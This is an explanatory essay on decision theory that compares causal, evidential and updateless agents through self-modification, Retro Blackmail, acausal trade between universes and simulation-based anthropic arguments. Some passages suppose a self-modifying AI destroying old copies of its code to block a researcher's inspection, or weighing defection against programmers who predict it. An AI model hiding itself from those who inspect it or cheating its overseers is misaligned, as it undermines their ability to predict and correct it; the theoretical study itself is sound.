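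Once the virus is out, an ordinary causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent could rewrite itself before anyone read its code, it would bind itself to refuse this kind of blackmail. The researcher would see that the new agent, son-of-CDT, won't pay, and would leave it alone.

In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows that it can, so she uses the original code to predict whether and how it would do so. If that code would lead the agent to bind itself to refuse her demand, she would not release the virus, and the agent would lose nothing.

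A causal agent turns the opportunity down. Let b be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. Since she decides by studying the old code, the agent treats b as independent of what it does now. It expects to lose $100 million × b if it stays as it is, because it will pay, and $150 million × b if it binds itself to refuse. So the modification looks worse if there is any chance of blackmail. The researcher can follow this reasoning too, so she concludes that the agent will stay as it is, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

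If the agent is certain the blackmail is coming, b is 1 and the modification looks $50 million worse. Soares and Fallenstein observe that such an agent would be willing to pay $49 million to *prevent* the change, even though the change would have protected it if its code had led it to accept.

Nor does the agent gain by acting before the researcher obtains the code. What she will obtain is the original version, and nothing the agent does to itself now affects how that version behaves. (A causal agent would have a good reason to destroy any old copies it could reach, since that would prevent her from reading them.)

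The researcher gains by not looking at the modified agent, even though that means ignoring newer information. If she were going to check it before deciding, a causal agent would bind itself, because that would cause her to hold back. If she checks with probability r, and is certain to release the virus when she doesn't check, the agent expects to lose $150 million × (1 − r) if it binds itself and $100 million if it doesn't. It therefore binds itself only if r is above one third. This threshold is much higher than the one in a thousand that was enough in Newcomb's problem, because refusing costs an extra $50 million whenever she doesn't check.

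Soares and Fallenstein take the case to show that programmers can't leave a causal agent to repair its own decision theory, because it would not end up with a satisfactory one. A defender of CDT can reply that the agent is making the best of a position it can no longer change. Both sides can agree that a causal agent free to rewrite itself however it likes would still be open to blackmail by anyone known to rely on its original code.

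### When a causal agent leaves itself alone

The formula for Vₜ(π) also shows when a causal agent has no reason to change. Suppose that nobody reads the policy, so that installing one policy instead of another makes no difference to s or o. Then Pₜ(s, o | do(π)) is the same for every policy, and the agent can choose the best act for each observation separately. That act is the one with the highest value of

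Σₛ Pₜ(s | o) · U(a, s)

which is exactly what an unmodified causal agent would choose after observing o. No successor can do better, so the agent keeps CDT. The same holds for a finite series of choices, if the agent's goals stay the same and it remembers what it has learned. One can show this by starting with the last choice and working backwards.

CDT is reflectively stable in problems where a policy affects the world only through the acts it produces. Yudkowsky calls these problems "action-determined", meaning that the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is what it has actually done. He claims that no algorithm can outperform a causal agent on them.

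That claim needs the restriction to finitely many choices. Meacham retells a case called Satan's Apple, from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of sizes ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and offers them to Eve one after another at ever shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any one piece can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to take only the first ten pieces, she would get about 0.999. Eve would benefit from being able to bind herself even though nobody predicts her and only her acts affect what she gets.

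When a causal agent wants to change itself, the change may not improve its reasoning. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box case, a superintelligence offers an agent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B. It can read the agent's thoughts, and it will kill the agent's young daughter unless the agent chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save her isn't good enough, because that would be choosing by consequences. An agent that can edit its own code should make itself choose alphabetically this once, for the same reason that the father in Parfit's robbery takes the drug.

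The content of son-of-CDT therefore depends on what the agent expects of its environment. Arbital's description assumes that other agents respond to what it will do and don't care how it reaches its decisions. An agent that expected to meet many superintelligences that favor agents that decide by alphabetical order would turn itself into something quite different. Schwarz raises a related difficulty with Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon rewards people for how they would act in another problem.

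Reflective stability is also only weak evidence that a theory is correct. Yudkowsky and Arbital point out that an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option would never replace its theory, because no rival comes before "alphabetical" in the dictionary.

### What the change requires

The agent must be able to rewrite itself in a way that its later self can't undo. Meacham notes that "binding" might mean either having an extra option now that settles what happens later or having the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower alone doesn't help a causal agent. If it plans to take one box but still decides by CDT when the time comes, it will take both. If it does take only one, it has stopped following CDT. A program with access to its own code may have the extra option, while people must rely on contracts, reputations and perhaps self-hypnosis.

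Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne use this point to defend standard decision theory, arguing that disasters like Eve's come from being unable to bind oneself and do not count against the theory she follows. Meacham disagrees. Even if the defence works, it covers only the losses that binding would have prevented. It doesn't cover the money that Son-of-CDT fails to get from the 6 a.m. predictor, or what it pays in Retro Blackmail, because in those cases the agent could have bound itself and chose not to.

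The agent also has to be willing to modify itself. Yudkowsky imagines one so proud of its rationality that it would refuse to become a one-boxer no matter how much money it was offered. CDT is stable for such an agent, but only because the agent values following CDT for its own sake.

The agent also needs some foresight, though not much. It has to change before the predictor examines it, so it must think such an encounter likely enough to justify the trouble. Becoming a one-boxer is worth $999,000 if an unerring predictor will examine the agent later. If rewriting itself costs $100, the agent should do it when the chance of meeting such a predictor is above about one in ten thousand. According to Arbital, we should expect a self-modifying AI that started with CDT to replace it at once if it anticipated any problems of this kind. But a causal agent that first hears of Newcomb's problem when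 it is standing in front of the boxes is too late to benefit from changing, whereas an updateless agent needs no warning.

Finally, somebody has to read the agent after the change and respond to what they find. Yudkowsky takes an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which the first player can trust the second or play safe, and the second can then keep faith or exploit the first. The second player gets the following payoffs:

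| | Second player keeps faith | Second player exploits |
|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 3 | 4 |
| First player plays safe | 1 | 2 |

The second player always gets 1 more by exploiting the first than by keeping faith. The first player expects this and plays safe, so the second gets 2. If the second player visibly binds itself to keep faith, the first does better to trust it, and the second gets 3. But if the first player can't see the commitment, it still plays safe, and the second gets only 1, less than if it had never committed.

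A causal agent can have reason to make itself a cooperator even when the other player predicts it imperfectly. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent might face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose they examine it after it has had the chance to rewrite itself, and cooperate if and only if they expect it to. With the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's earlier example, the agent's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it becomes a cooperator and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it remains a defector. It would become a cooperator as long as the programmers' accuracy was above 75%. If they had examined it only before the rewrite, a causal agent would remain a defector however accurate they were.

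## Is there a safe moment to defect against another universe?

The programmers in the last example can inspect the agent after it rewrites itself, so the rewrite can influence what they do. A partner in another universe can never inspect the agent, but mako yass argues that the agent will still deal honestly with such a partner, because it never reaches a moment when it could safely cheat.

### Ways to cheat a stranger

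The triangle-lover in universe A never learns whether its partner has made any triangles, so it can't hold off until they exist and then refuse to make spheres. If the universes don't share a time order, it doesn't make sense to ask whether the partner has made them yet.

Besides waiting, an agent could cheat by doing less than it promised while appearing to cooperate fully, as people who cooperate for a reward often do. Oesterheld points out that this makes sense if the other party responds to what it observes. But a partner in another universe can't observe the agent. If it responds to anything, it responds to its best estimate of what the agent will really do, including any plan to do the job badly. The same holds if the partners rely on similar reasoning instead of detailed prediction, because half-hearted effort by one is then evidence of half-hearted effort by the other.

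In the twenty-player donation game, a player named Dennis would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the others have no reason to adopt it. He found the rule by looking for an exemption for himself, and a player named Dana who reasons the same way will look for an exemption for Dana. If Dennis defects on these grounds, he should expect the others to defect too.

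An agent could try a more elaborate trick and rewrite itself to do the opposite of whatever the others do, hoping to defect while they cooperate. Oesterheld replies that once the agent has handed its choice to the new algorithm, it can no longer simply decide to defect. It could have defected without the rewrite if its choices had no connection with the others' to begin with. If there was a connection, its decision to rewrite itself is evidence that the others are doing the same.

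These replies all treat the agent's choice as evidence about its partner, so they will persuade only an agent that gives weight to such evidence.

### What an evidential agent needs

An evidential agent makes the triangle and sphere trade if its own cooperation raises the probability that its partner cooperates by more than one third. Oesterheld derives the general rule that the benefit a partner can provide, multiplied by this rise in probability, must exceed what the agent gives up.

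In the examples below, c is the probability that the partner cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and d the probability that the partner cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3c − 1 and defecting is worth 3d:

| c | d | Rise | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 2.70 |
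| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

An agent that is almost sure its partner will cooperate may still defect, as in the third row. In the last row, the agent cooperates even though it thinks its partner probably won't.

As long as the agent has learned nothing decisive about what its partner does, its own choice is still evidence about that, just as its choice is evidence about what is in box B when the box is opaque. An evidential agent therefore doesn't need to be updateless to make this trade.

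An evidential agent's reason to cooperate doesn't depend on the lack of a shared time order. Newcomb's predictor has already made her decision when the agent chooses, and an evidential agent still takes one box. This helps the argument, because some of the places people call other universes do have a common history. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any theory on which reality contains many civilizations that can't reach each other, including one on which ordinary space is infinite. Civilizations in such a space could all date events from the big bang, and one of them might work out that a distant partner must have acted a billion years ago, but an evidential agent could still have reason to cooperate with that partner.

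It is harder to say whether the rise in probability would ever be as large as one third. Oesterheld notes that an act done for a particular reason is evidence only about agents who know of that reason and care about it. If the triangle-lover makes spheres because of an argument about acausal trade, it learns nothing about agents who have never considered the argument. For a partner picked at random, the rise would probably be tiny. Oesterheld answers that a tiny rise may be enough because there are so many agents. If cooperating raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, the agent can expect ten million more cooperators, even if many others take the benefits and give nothing back.

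But large numbers multiply the costs too. Agents who share the triangle-lover's values may be especially likely to reason as it does, and if they all make spheres, the multiverse loses a great many triangles. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two sets of values, each of which every player is equally likely to have. A player who cooperates produces 2 units for each set of values, and a player who defects produces 3 units for its own and nothing for the other. Suppose all the players make the same choice. If there are only two of them, a player expects 4 from cooperation and 4.5 from defection, because half the time the other player has the same values and would have served them better by defecting. With n players, cooperation is worth 2n and defection 1.5n + 1.5, so cooperation is better if there are more than three. With ten players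 it is worth 20 and defection 16.5. (Treutlein speaks of ten players, but his equations allow for ten others and give 22 and 18.)

The same reasoning applies to triangles and spheres. Suppose the agent's choice is equally strong evidence about a vast number of others, of whom a fraction f want spheres and the rest want triangles. If they all cooperate, the agent gains 3 units from each sphere-lover and loses 1 from each triangle-lover, so cooperation is better if 3f > 1 − f, or f > 1/4. An evidential agent that thought more than three quarters of the agents who reason like it also wanted triangles would do better to keep making triangles.

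### Knowing without seeing

An agent can find out what others are doing without observing them. Oesterheld illustrates this with a story about a devious postal worker. Twenty people are playing the donation game by post. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. You have written "C" on your card and taken it to the post office. The postal worker has spent years betting on these games and now almost always predicts people's replies correctly. He tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect and one will cooperate, then hands back your card with a pen.

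You will get $2 from the one cooperator whatever you do, so changing your card to "D" raises your winnings from $2 to $7. If he had told you that all nineteen would cooperate, changing it would have raised them from $38 to $43. Your choice was good evidence about the others when you knew nothing else about them, but it adds almost nothing to such a reliable forecast, so an evidential agent changes its card.

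The postal worker has been telling everybody what the others will do, which is why nearly everybody defects. If you defect too, nineteen players get $7 each and one gets nothing, although all twenty could have had $38 each. A player would gain from being the only one to hear a forecast, but when all the players hear one, they all lose.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to such information in a similar way. Oesterheld quotes a summary of prisoner's dilemma experiments in which 97% of participants defected after learning that the other player had defected, and 84% after learning that the other player had cooperated. When they weren't told, only 63% defected. Evidential reasoning would explain the difference, because a participant's choice is evidence about the other player's choice only while the latter is unknown. But the usual explanation is that the participants were irrational,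 and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong evidential intuitions.

Nobody can carry a forecast from universe B to universe A, but an agent might be able to make its own. mako yass suggested that advanced civilizations could become confident about distant partners by simulating the histories of other civilizations. Suppose the triangle-lover's simulation is good enough to show that its partner makes triangles. The triangle-lover is then in the same position as an agent looking at a full box. The probability that its partner cooperates is close to 1 whether or not the triangle-lover makes spheres, so an evidential agent defects. The simulation has created a safe moment to defect, but a partner that foresees this won't make the triangles.

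The forecast doesn't have to be perfect to have this effect. Suppose that c is 0.8 and d is 0.2 before the agent makes any forecast. It then makes one that is right with probability r whatever the partner does, with errors that have nothing to do with the agent's own choice. If the forecast is that the partner will cooperate, Bayes' theorem changes the two probabilities to

c′ = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r))

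d′ = 0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8(1 − r))

If r is 0.8, these are about 0.94 and 0.50. The difference is 0.44, so the agent still cooperates. If r is 0.9, they are about 0.97 and 0.69, a difference of 0.28, so it defects. It switches to defecting when r reaches about 0.87. The threshold is the same if the forecast is that the partner will defect.

This makes acausal trade difficult, because the partners need to predict each other well. Trade is still possible if the agent knows how its partner's choice depends on its own but not which choice the partner will make. If it knows that the partner will match whatever it does, c − d is 1, whereas if it knows that the partner will cooperate, c − d is 0. It isn't obvious that two agents trying to predict each other can learn that their choices will match without also learning what the other will choose.

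An updateless agent doesn't have to stop cooperating when it hears a pessimistic forecast. If every player has committed to cooperating whatever the postal worker tells them, such a forecast can't be self-fulfilling. Oesterheld argues that agents who accept this reasoning would want to make that commitment before they hear any forecast. An evidential agent therefore doesn't need to be updateless as long as it doesn't know its partner's choice, but if it expects to become a very good forecaster, it has reason to commit to cooperating before it does.

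### Why a causal agent defects anyway

A causal agent can safely defect at any moment, because defecting saves it 1 unit whether or not it knows what its partner has done.

A causal agent also has no reason to rewrite itself, since nothing it installs can affect the partner. If the partner makes triangles with probability p, becoming a cooperator is worth 3p − 1 and keeping CDT is worth 3p. The agent would therefore turn down a rewrite that took no resources, and would give up almost 1 unit to avoid a compulsory one. This is true even if the partner can deduce with certainty what the agent will turn itself into. The partner's action would then depend logically on whether the agent rewrites itself, but CDT counts only causal dependence.

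The missing time order between universes doesn't lead Son-of-CDT to cooperate with a partner in universe B. Son-of-CDT takes both boxes from the 6 a.m. predictor because she scanned the agent before its rewrite at 7. The partner doesn't act before the rewrite, but the rewrite doesn't affect the partner either, and a causal agent treats whatever it can't affect as fixed. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor as acting as if it controlled only things that are both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. Nothing in universe B is downstream of anything in universe A. Building further agents doesn't remove this restriction, because they all treat the original rewrite as the dividing line. A UDT agent has no such restriction, so it can bargain across the multiverse.

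dxu, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, concludes that a causal agent has no real way to fix itself, because its successor still neglects correlations that existed before the rewrite. A defender of CDT would deny that this is a fault in need of fixing. But both sides can agree on what the agent will do, and it won't make spheres for universe B. (This assumes that the agent is sure it isn't itself a simulation that its partner is running, since its choice could then have effects in universe B.)

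Because agents in different universes are isolated from each other, they have no safe moment to defect, but they also lack the ordinary reasons to be honest. *Acausal Trade* compares playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself in the next room with playing against one in another universe. Copies in neighboring rooms will interact afterwards, so even a causal agent might cooperate for fear of what its copy would do when they met. Copies in different universes will never interact, and the entry uses the term "fully" acausal trade only for dealings between them.

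### Branches that split after the commitment

Oesterheld allows one exception to his conclusion that a causal agent's commitments don't reach other universes. According to the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum process occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Blackshaw and Franklin, in an encyclopedia chapter, explain that some of these branches differ only slightly from ours and others are completely alien. Agents in different branches can't affect each other, but they share a past. If an agent rewrites itself on Monday and the world splits on Tuesday, the rewrite helps to cause what the agent does in every resulting branch. This is like the agent hypnotising itself the day before somebody copies it, except that the copying happens naturally and all the time.

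Suppose that a quantum event on Tuesday will leave the agent wanting triangles in one branch and spheres in another. Each successor will value its preferred shape in both branches, and will be able to give up 1 unit of it to make 3 units of the other's. On Monday, the agent cares equally about both successors getting what they will want. If it does nothing, both will defect and gain nothing. If it binds itself to cooperate, each will gain 2 units on net, so a causal agent binds itself. By Tuesday evening it is too late, because each successor would save 1 unit by defecting and neither can affect the other.

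The successors have something to trade only because they want different things. An agent whose goals never changed would mostly need to coordinate with its other branches. Oesterheld suggests, however, that a causal agent has good reason to commit its future selves to cooperate with each other, so that tomorrow's self cooperates with the self thirty years from now. Such a commitment would also apply to the huge number of branches those selves will occupy.

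The exception might also cover some agents who aren't its successors. If a researcher studies the rewritten agent on Monday night, her counterparts in all the later branches will remember what she learned. Their predictions causally depend on the rewrite, so Son-of-CDT has a reason to keep its bargains with them.

The exception doesn't cover a branch that split off on Sunday. The agent in that branch may be almost identical and may rewrite itself on Monday in exactly the same way, but neither rewrite causes the other. For the same reason, the exception doesn't cover distant regions of space or universes with different laws. It also depends on a disputed interpretation of physics. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted it.

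### In what sense is defection unstable?

To say that an agent will usually correct the theory that makes it defect is to suggest that defection is unstable. That might mean that a later self would abandon the plan to defect, that the agent would rewrite itself, that a player could gain by switching alone, or that rivals would eventually displace agents who defect. The answers for this trade are as follows:

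| | Causal agent that defects | Evidential agent that cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Would a later self abandon the plan? | No | Only if it learns what its partner does |
| Would the agent rewrite itself? | Not for the sake of this trade | Only if it expects to learn what its partner does |
| Would it gain by switching alone? | No, it would lose 1 | Yes, it would gain 1 |
| Would rivals displace it? | Depends on its environment | Depends on its environment |

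Because there is no safe moment to defect, cooperation is stable for an evidential agent. Once it sets out to cooperate, it won't abandon the plan as long as it doesn't know what its partner does. But the absence of a safe moment doesn't make defection unstable for a causal agent, because it gives that agent no reason to make spheres.

Treutlein proves that if payoffs are separable, the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, apart from ties, is one in which all the players pursue their own values in their own universes and ignore everybody else. Payoffs are separable when what a player gets is the sum of separate contributions from each player's act. This is true for someone who wants to maximize total happiness in the multiverse, but not for someone who cares about average happiness. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player can expect to gain by changing only its own act, given its beliefs about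 the other players' values and acts. With separable payoffs, such a change affects only that player's own contribution, so its best act is the one that contributes most to its own payoff, whatever the others do.

For evidential reasoners, he uses a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn called a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about what all the players will do, under which every act that a player might choose is the best one by evidential standards. In the triangle and sphere trade, suppose both players believe that they will both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, where ε is tiny. Given that it cooperates, a player expects 2, and given that it defects, it expects 0. This remains true as ε shrinks towards zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. (The calculation needs a tiny ε because there is no way to work out what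 to expect given an act that has no chance of happening.)

Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If each player thinks the other has a tiny chance ε of cooperating, regardless of the player's own choice, then each expects 3ε from defecting and 3ε − 1 from cooperating, so both defect. Evidential reasoning is therefore consistent with either outcome, depending on what the players believe about each other. Treutlein shows that any outcome that improves on the Nash equilibrium for some players, without making others worse off, is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept rules out very little. It also requires the players to share the same beliefs about what each kind of agent will do. He concedes that this assumes too much unless something like repeated dealings or mutual simulation aligns their beliefs.

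Even if no party to a multiverse-wide compromise wants to defect alone, several might all do better by leaving together and making a smaller bargain among themselves. Treutlein proves that if payoffs are separable, there is always some compromise that no group can improve on in this way. The proof assumes that each group expects the worst that outsiders could do while efficiently pursuing their own interests. If the outsiders would instead go back to pursuing their own values separately, there may be no such compromise. The absence of a safe moment to defect doesn't prevent a group from leaving, because its members don't need to wait for anyone else to comply first.

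## What if the agent may itself be the simulation?

A causal agent makes no spheres for universe B because it believes that nothing it does can have effects there. That belief may be wrong if its partner predicts it by running a simulation. The original agent in universe A and a copy on a computer in universe B then go through the same reasoning. The copy's choice affects universe B, because the partner observes it and responds. An agent that can't tell which of the two it is may therefore have a causal reason to cooperate, without changing its decision theory.

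### A copy in the predictor's head

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this idea to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. He argues that people can base a choice on anything they like. Someone facing the boxes might remember a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar, count the letters in their names, and take one box because the total is odd. A reliable predictor has to foresee all of this, so he concludes that she must be running a simulation detailed enough to amount to a second copy of the person. Because the copy sees the same boxes and has the same thoughts, the person can't know that they aren't the copy. If they are, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in.

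*Outside the Box*, an article from FQxI, which funds research on the foundations of physics, credits the same answer to Radford Neal, another computer scientist, who published it in 2006.

Several of Aaronson's readers doubted that a predictor needs a complete copy of a person. One pointed out that if the argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. This is a real difficulty, because the more agents cooperate for a well-known reason, the easier they are to predict without simulation, and the less likely any of them is to be a simulation.

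Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what the doubt is worth. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box instead of two gets the original $1,000,000 more. If it is the original, taking one box costs it $1,000. At even odds, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is the better choice whenever the agent thinks the probability that it is the simulation is above about one in a thousand, so the argument works at far less than even odds.

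### The same sum for triangles and spheres

The trade between universes needs a much higher probability. Let p be the probability that the triangle-lover is its partner's simulation. If it is, making spheres causes the partner to make 3 units of triangles, and costs nothing because the simulated spheres use up no real resources. If it is the original, making spheres costs 1 unit of triangles and has no effect on the partner. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

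3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

A causal agent cooperates if p is above one quarter. It expects to gain 1 unit by cooperating at p = 0.5, and to lose 0.6 units by cooperating at p = 0.1.

The agent might also be a simulation that somebody runs for entertainment and whose choices affect nobody. Such possibilities add nothing to either side of the comparison. If s is the probability that the agent is the simulation its partner relies on, and o is the probability that it is the original, the test is whether 3s is greater than o. The threshold of one quarter for s applies when these are the only two possibilities.

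### What the sum takes for granted

The argument works only if the simulated agent cares about what the original gets. A commenter objected to Aaronson that in a simulated world the predictor could wait for the choice before deciding what the boxes hold. Aaronson replied that even for someone in a simulation, the goal is by assumption to maximise the expected earnings of the person in the real world. A simulated person who will be switched off after choosing, and who cares only about their own future, has no use for a million dollars that goes to somebody else. A selfish agent therefore gains nothing from one-boxing if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the original. At even odds it expects to lose $500 by one-boxing, so it takes both boxes.

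The triangle-lover is better placed than a selfish person. It must already value triangles in universe B, or the trade would be worth nothing to it. A faithful simulation of it would value the same triangles, so the agent and its simulation don't have to care about each other.

The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is the simulation. Patrick Hayden, a physicist quoted by FQxI, says it is widely believed that a good enough simulation of a brain would have conscious experience just like the original's. Someone who rejected that belief could take their own experience as proof that they are real. To get round this, Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. The agent might then treat a prediction that always matches its act as a copy of itself, even if the predictor never literally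 simulated it. This extends the argument to many more predictors, but makes it look less like ordinary causal reasoning. The paper itself calls the grounds for one-boxing causalist "or perhaps pseudo-causalist".

Finally, the simulation's choice has to determine what the partner does. The triangle-lover has no reason to cooperate with a partner that studies it out of curiosity or that would make triangles anyway.

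This last condition is hard to meet if there are very many civilisations. In a forum thread called *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, one participant says that even causal agents can trade through simulations. Another objects that nobody could simulate every civilisation in the multiverse. Traders would have to study a sample and use its statistics to decide how to treat the rest, so a civilisation outside the sample could take the benefits without giving anything in return. The reply is that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated about a million times on average. Those running the simulations could reward only civilisations that they see doing the same. The participants don't settle whether civilisations could reach that arrangement. The reply shows that a causal agent needn't expect every civilisation to simulate it. But some civilisation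 must, because the agent's choice has no effect on a partner who looks only at a sample of other civilisations.

### How likely is it to be the simulation?

Even odds of being the simulation are natural if the predictor always runs exactly one copy, but harder to justify if she runs a copy only some of the time.

Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She could achieve this by tossing a coin. On heads she fills box B at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. There is one agent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

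This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which Beauty is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of one half, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say one third, because on average only one in three wakings follows heads. For the agent facing the boxes, the probability of being the simulation is ¼ on the halfer view (half of the ½ that goes to tails) and ⅓ on the thirder view, and either is high enough for it to one-box.

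In the trade, the choice between them can matter. Suppose the partner simulates the triangle-lover with probability r and copies what the simulation does, and otherwise decides without regard to it. Then

- halfing gives p = r/2, which is above one quarter when r is above one half;
- thirding gives p = r/(1 + r), which is above one quarter when r is above one third.

If r is 0.4, p is 0.2 for a halfer, who defects, and about 0.29 for a thirder, who cooperates. An agent choosing a policy in advance would want to cooperate, because 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 is positive. The thirder cooperates when r is above one third. An evidential agent uses the same threshold, because r is how much its cooperation raises the probability that its partner cooperates.

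That agreement isn't an accident. Generalised thirding, also known as the self-indication assumption, says that the probability of being in situation i is

P(i) = n(i) / Σⱼ n(j)

where n(i) is the expected number of agents in that situation. A thirder therefore weights the effect of each possible copy's act by how many such copies there will be on average. Multiplying the result by the total expected number of agents gives the advantage of the policy as seen in advance. With the 75% predictor, a thirder finds one-boxing better by about $332,667, and there are 1.5 agents on average, which gives $499,000. That is the difference between the $750,000 that a one-boxing policy is worth in advance and the $251,000 that a two-boxing policy is worth.

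The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this in 1997, for problems in which everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of it. They showed that the best policy in advance is always one that a causal agent who uses thirding could follow. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, reached the same result while looking for a simpler way to describe what an updateless agent does. (In a "memoryless Cartesian environment", the agent chooses on the basis of its current observation alone, and any simulation of it counts as another place where it makes that choice.)

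### Which partners could be running simulations?

Some partners resemble the triangle-lover without being copies of it, and others respond to it in complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues ask when an agent could treat such a partner as if it were running simulations.

Let q be the probability with which the agent cooperates, and F(q) the probability with which its partner does. If the partner runs one simulation and copies it, F(q) is q. If the partner runs two and cooperates only when both of them do, F(q) is q². The paper proves that some fixed number of simulations can reproduce F exactly if and only if F is a polynomial that can be written, using the probabilities of the agent's acts, without any negative coefficients. For example,

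F(q) = 1/6 + 2q² − (4/3)q³

looks as though it fails, but rewriting it in terms of q and 1 − q removes the minus sign. It describes a partner that runs three simulations, sees what the majority do, and does the same with probability 5/6.

Some smooth relationships can't arise from any fixed number of simulations. Under F(q) = 4q(1 − q), for example, the partner always defects if the agent always defects, and always cooperates if the agent tosses a fair coin. But every simulation of the coin-tossing agent might happen to defect, and then the partner couldn't distinguish it from an agent that always defects.

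The paper handles such cases in two ways. If F is continuous, enough simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and as the approximation improves, the best policies for the approximate problem approach the best policies for the real one. If F is also differentiable, the agent needs to model only how its partner would respond to small changes in the policy the agent already expects to follow. The paper then replaces the simulations with "generalised generalised thirding", in which the agent assigns itself some probability of being each thing that depends on it, with more weight on things that respond more strongly. In all these differentiable cases, CDT permits the policy that is best in advance.

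The method fails if F can be discontinuous, as it is when a partner makes triangles only if the agent is certain to cooperate. The paper proves that in at least one such problem, no reasonable theory of who the agent might be makes CDT permit the best policy. A theory is reasonable if it gives the agent some chance of being any exact copy that might exist and no chance of being in a situation that can't arise.

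The results also require the copies to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation leaves. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor fills a box at random. An agent whose coin tosses are independent of its copy's can choose a box at random and expect to make $0.50. If the two always make the same choice, the box they take is always empty, and the best policy is to decline. But an agent that thinks it may be the original will see that one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding $3, so it pays for that box.

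### Permitting a policy is not choosing it

CDT "permits" a policy if an agent that expects to follow it wherever it may be has no causal reason to act differently now. Several policies can pass this test, and some may be bad. Taylor compares them to Nash equilibria in a game between players who all want the same thing but might do better if they all changed together.

This can happen in the trade if the partner is cautious. Suppose the partner runs two simulations of the triangle-lover and makes triangles only if both make spheres. Including the real triangle-lover, there are three agents, so a thirder thinks it has a 2/3 chance of being a simulation. If it is, its cooperation matters only if the other simulation also cooperates, which happens with probability q. Its gain from cooperating is therefore (2/3) × 3q − 1/3, or 2q − 1/3.

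| Probability q with which the agent expects to cooperate | Value of the policy in advance (3q² − q) | Gain from cooperating now (2q − 1/3) | Does CDT permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/3 | Yes |
| 1/6 | −1/12 | 0 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 5/3 | Yes |

An agent that expects to cooperate will cooperate and get 2. An agent that expects to defect will defect and get 0, even though the same beliefs about simulations would have supported cooperation. An agent can even settle on cooperating one time in six, which is the worst policy. The causal test can detect only the effect of slight changes, and at that point a slight change in either direction makes almost no difference to the policy's value.

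Cooper and colleagues give an example with less simple numbers. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, faces the choice twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she responds to Dorothea's policy according to the majority-of-three formula above. Dorothea can treat Theodora as running six simulations of her, three for each awakening, so if Dorothea is a thirder, she thinks there is only a 1/7 chance that she is the real Dorothea.

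Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which gives her an expected payoff of about 2.19. CDT permits this, but it also permits her to always defect, which gives her about 2.08, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which gives her about 1.68, the lowest expected payoff available to her. An updateless agent would choose the best policy, but a causal agent needs something else to lead it to that choice, such as a good reason to expect that it will cooperate.

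### Does the safe moment come back?

An evidential agent can safely defect once it learns what its partner has done. A causal agent that cooperates because it might be a simulation instead has reason to defect if it learns that it is the original. It stops making spheres once p, the probability that it is a simulation, falls below one quarter.

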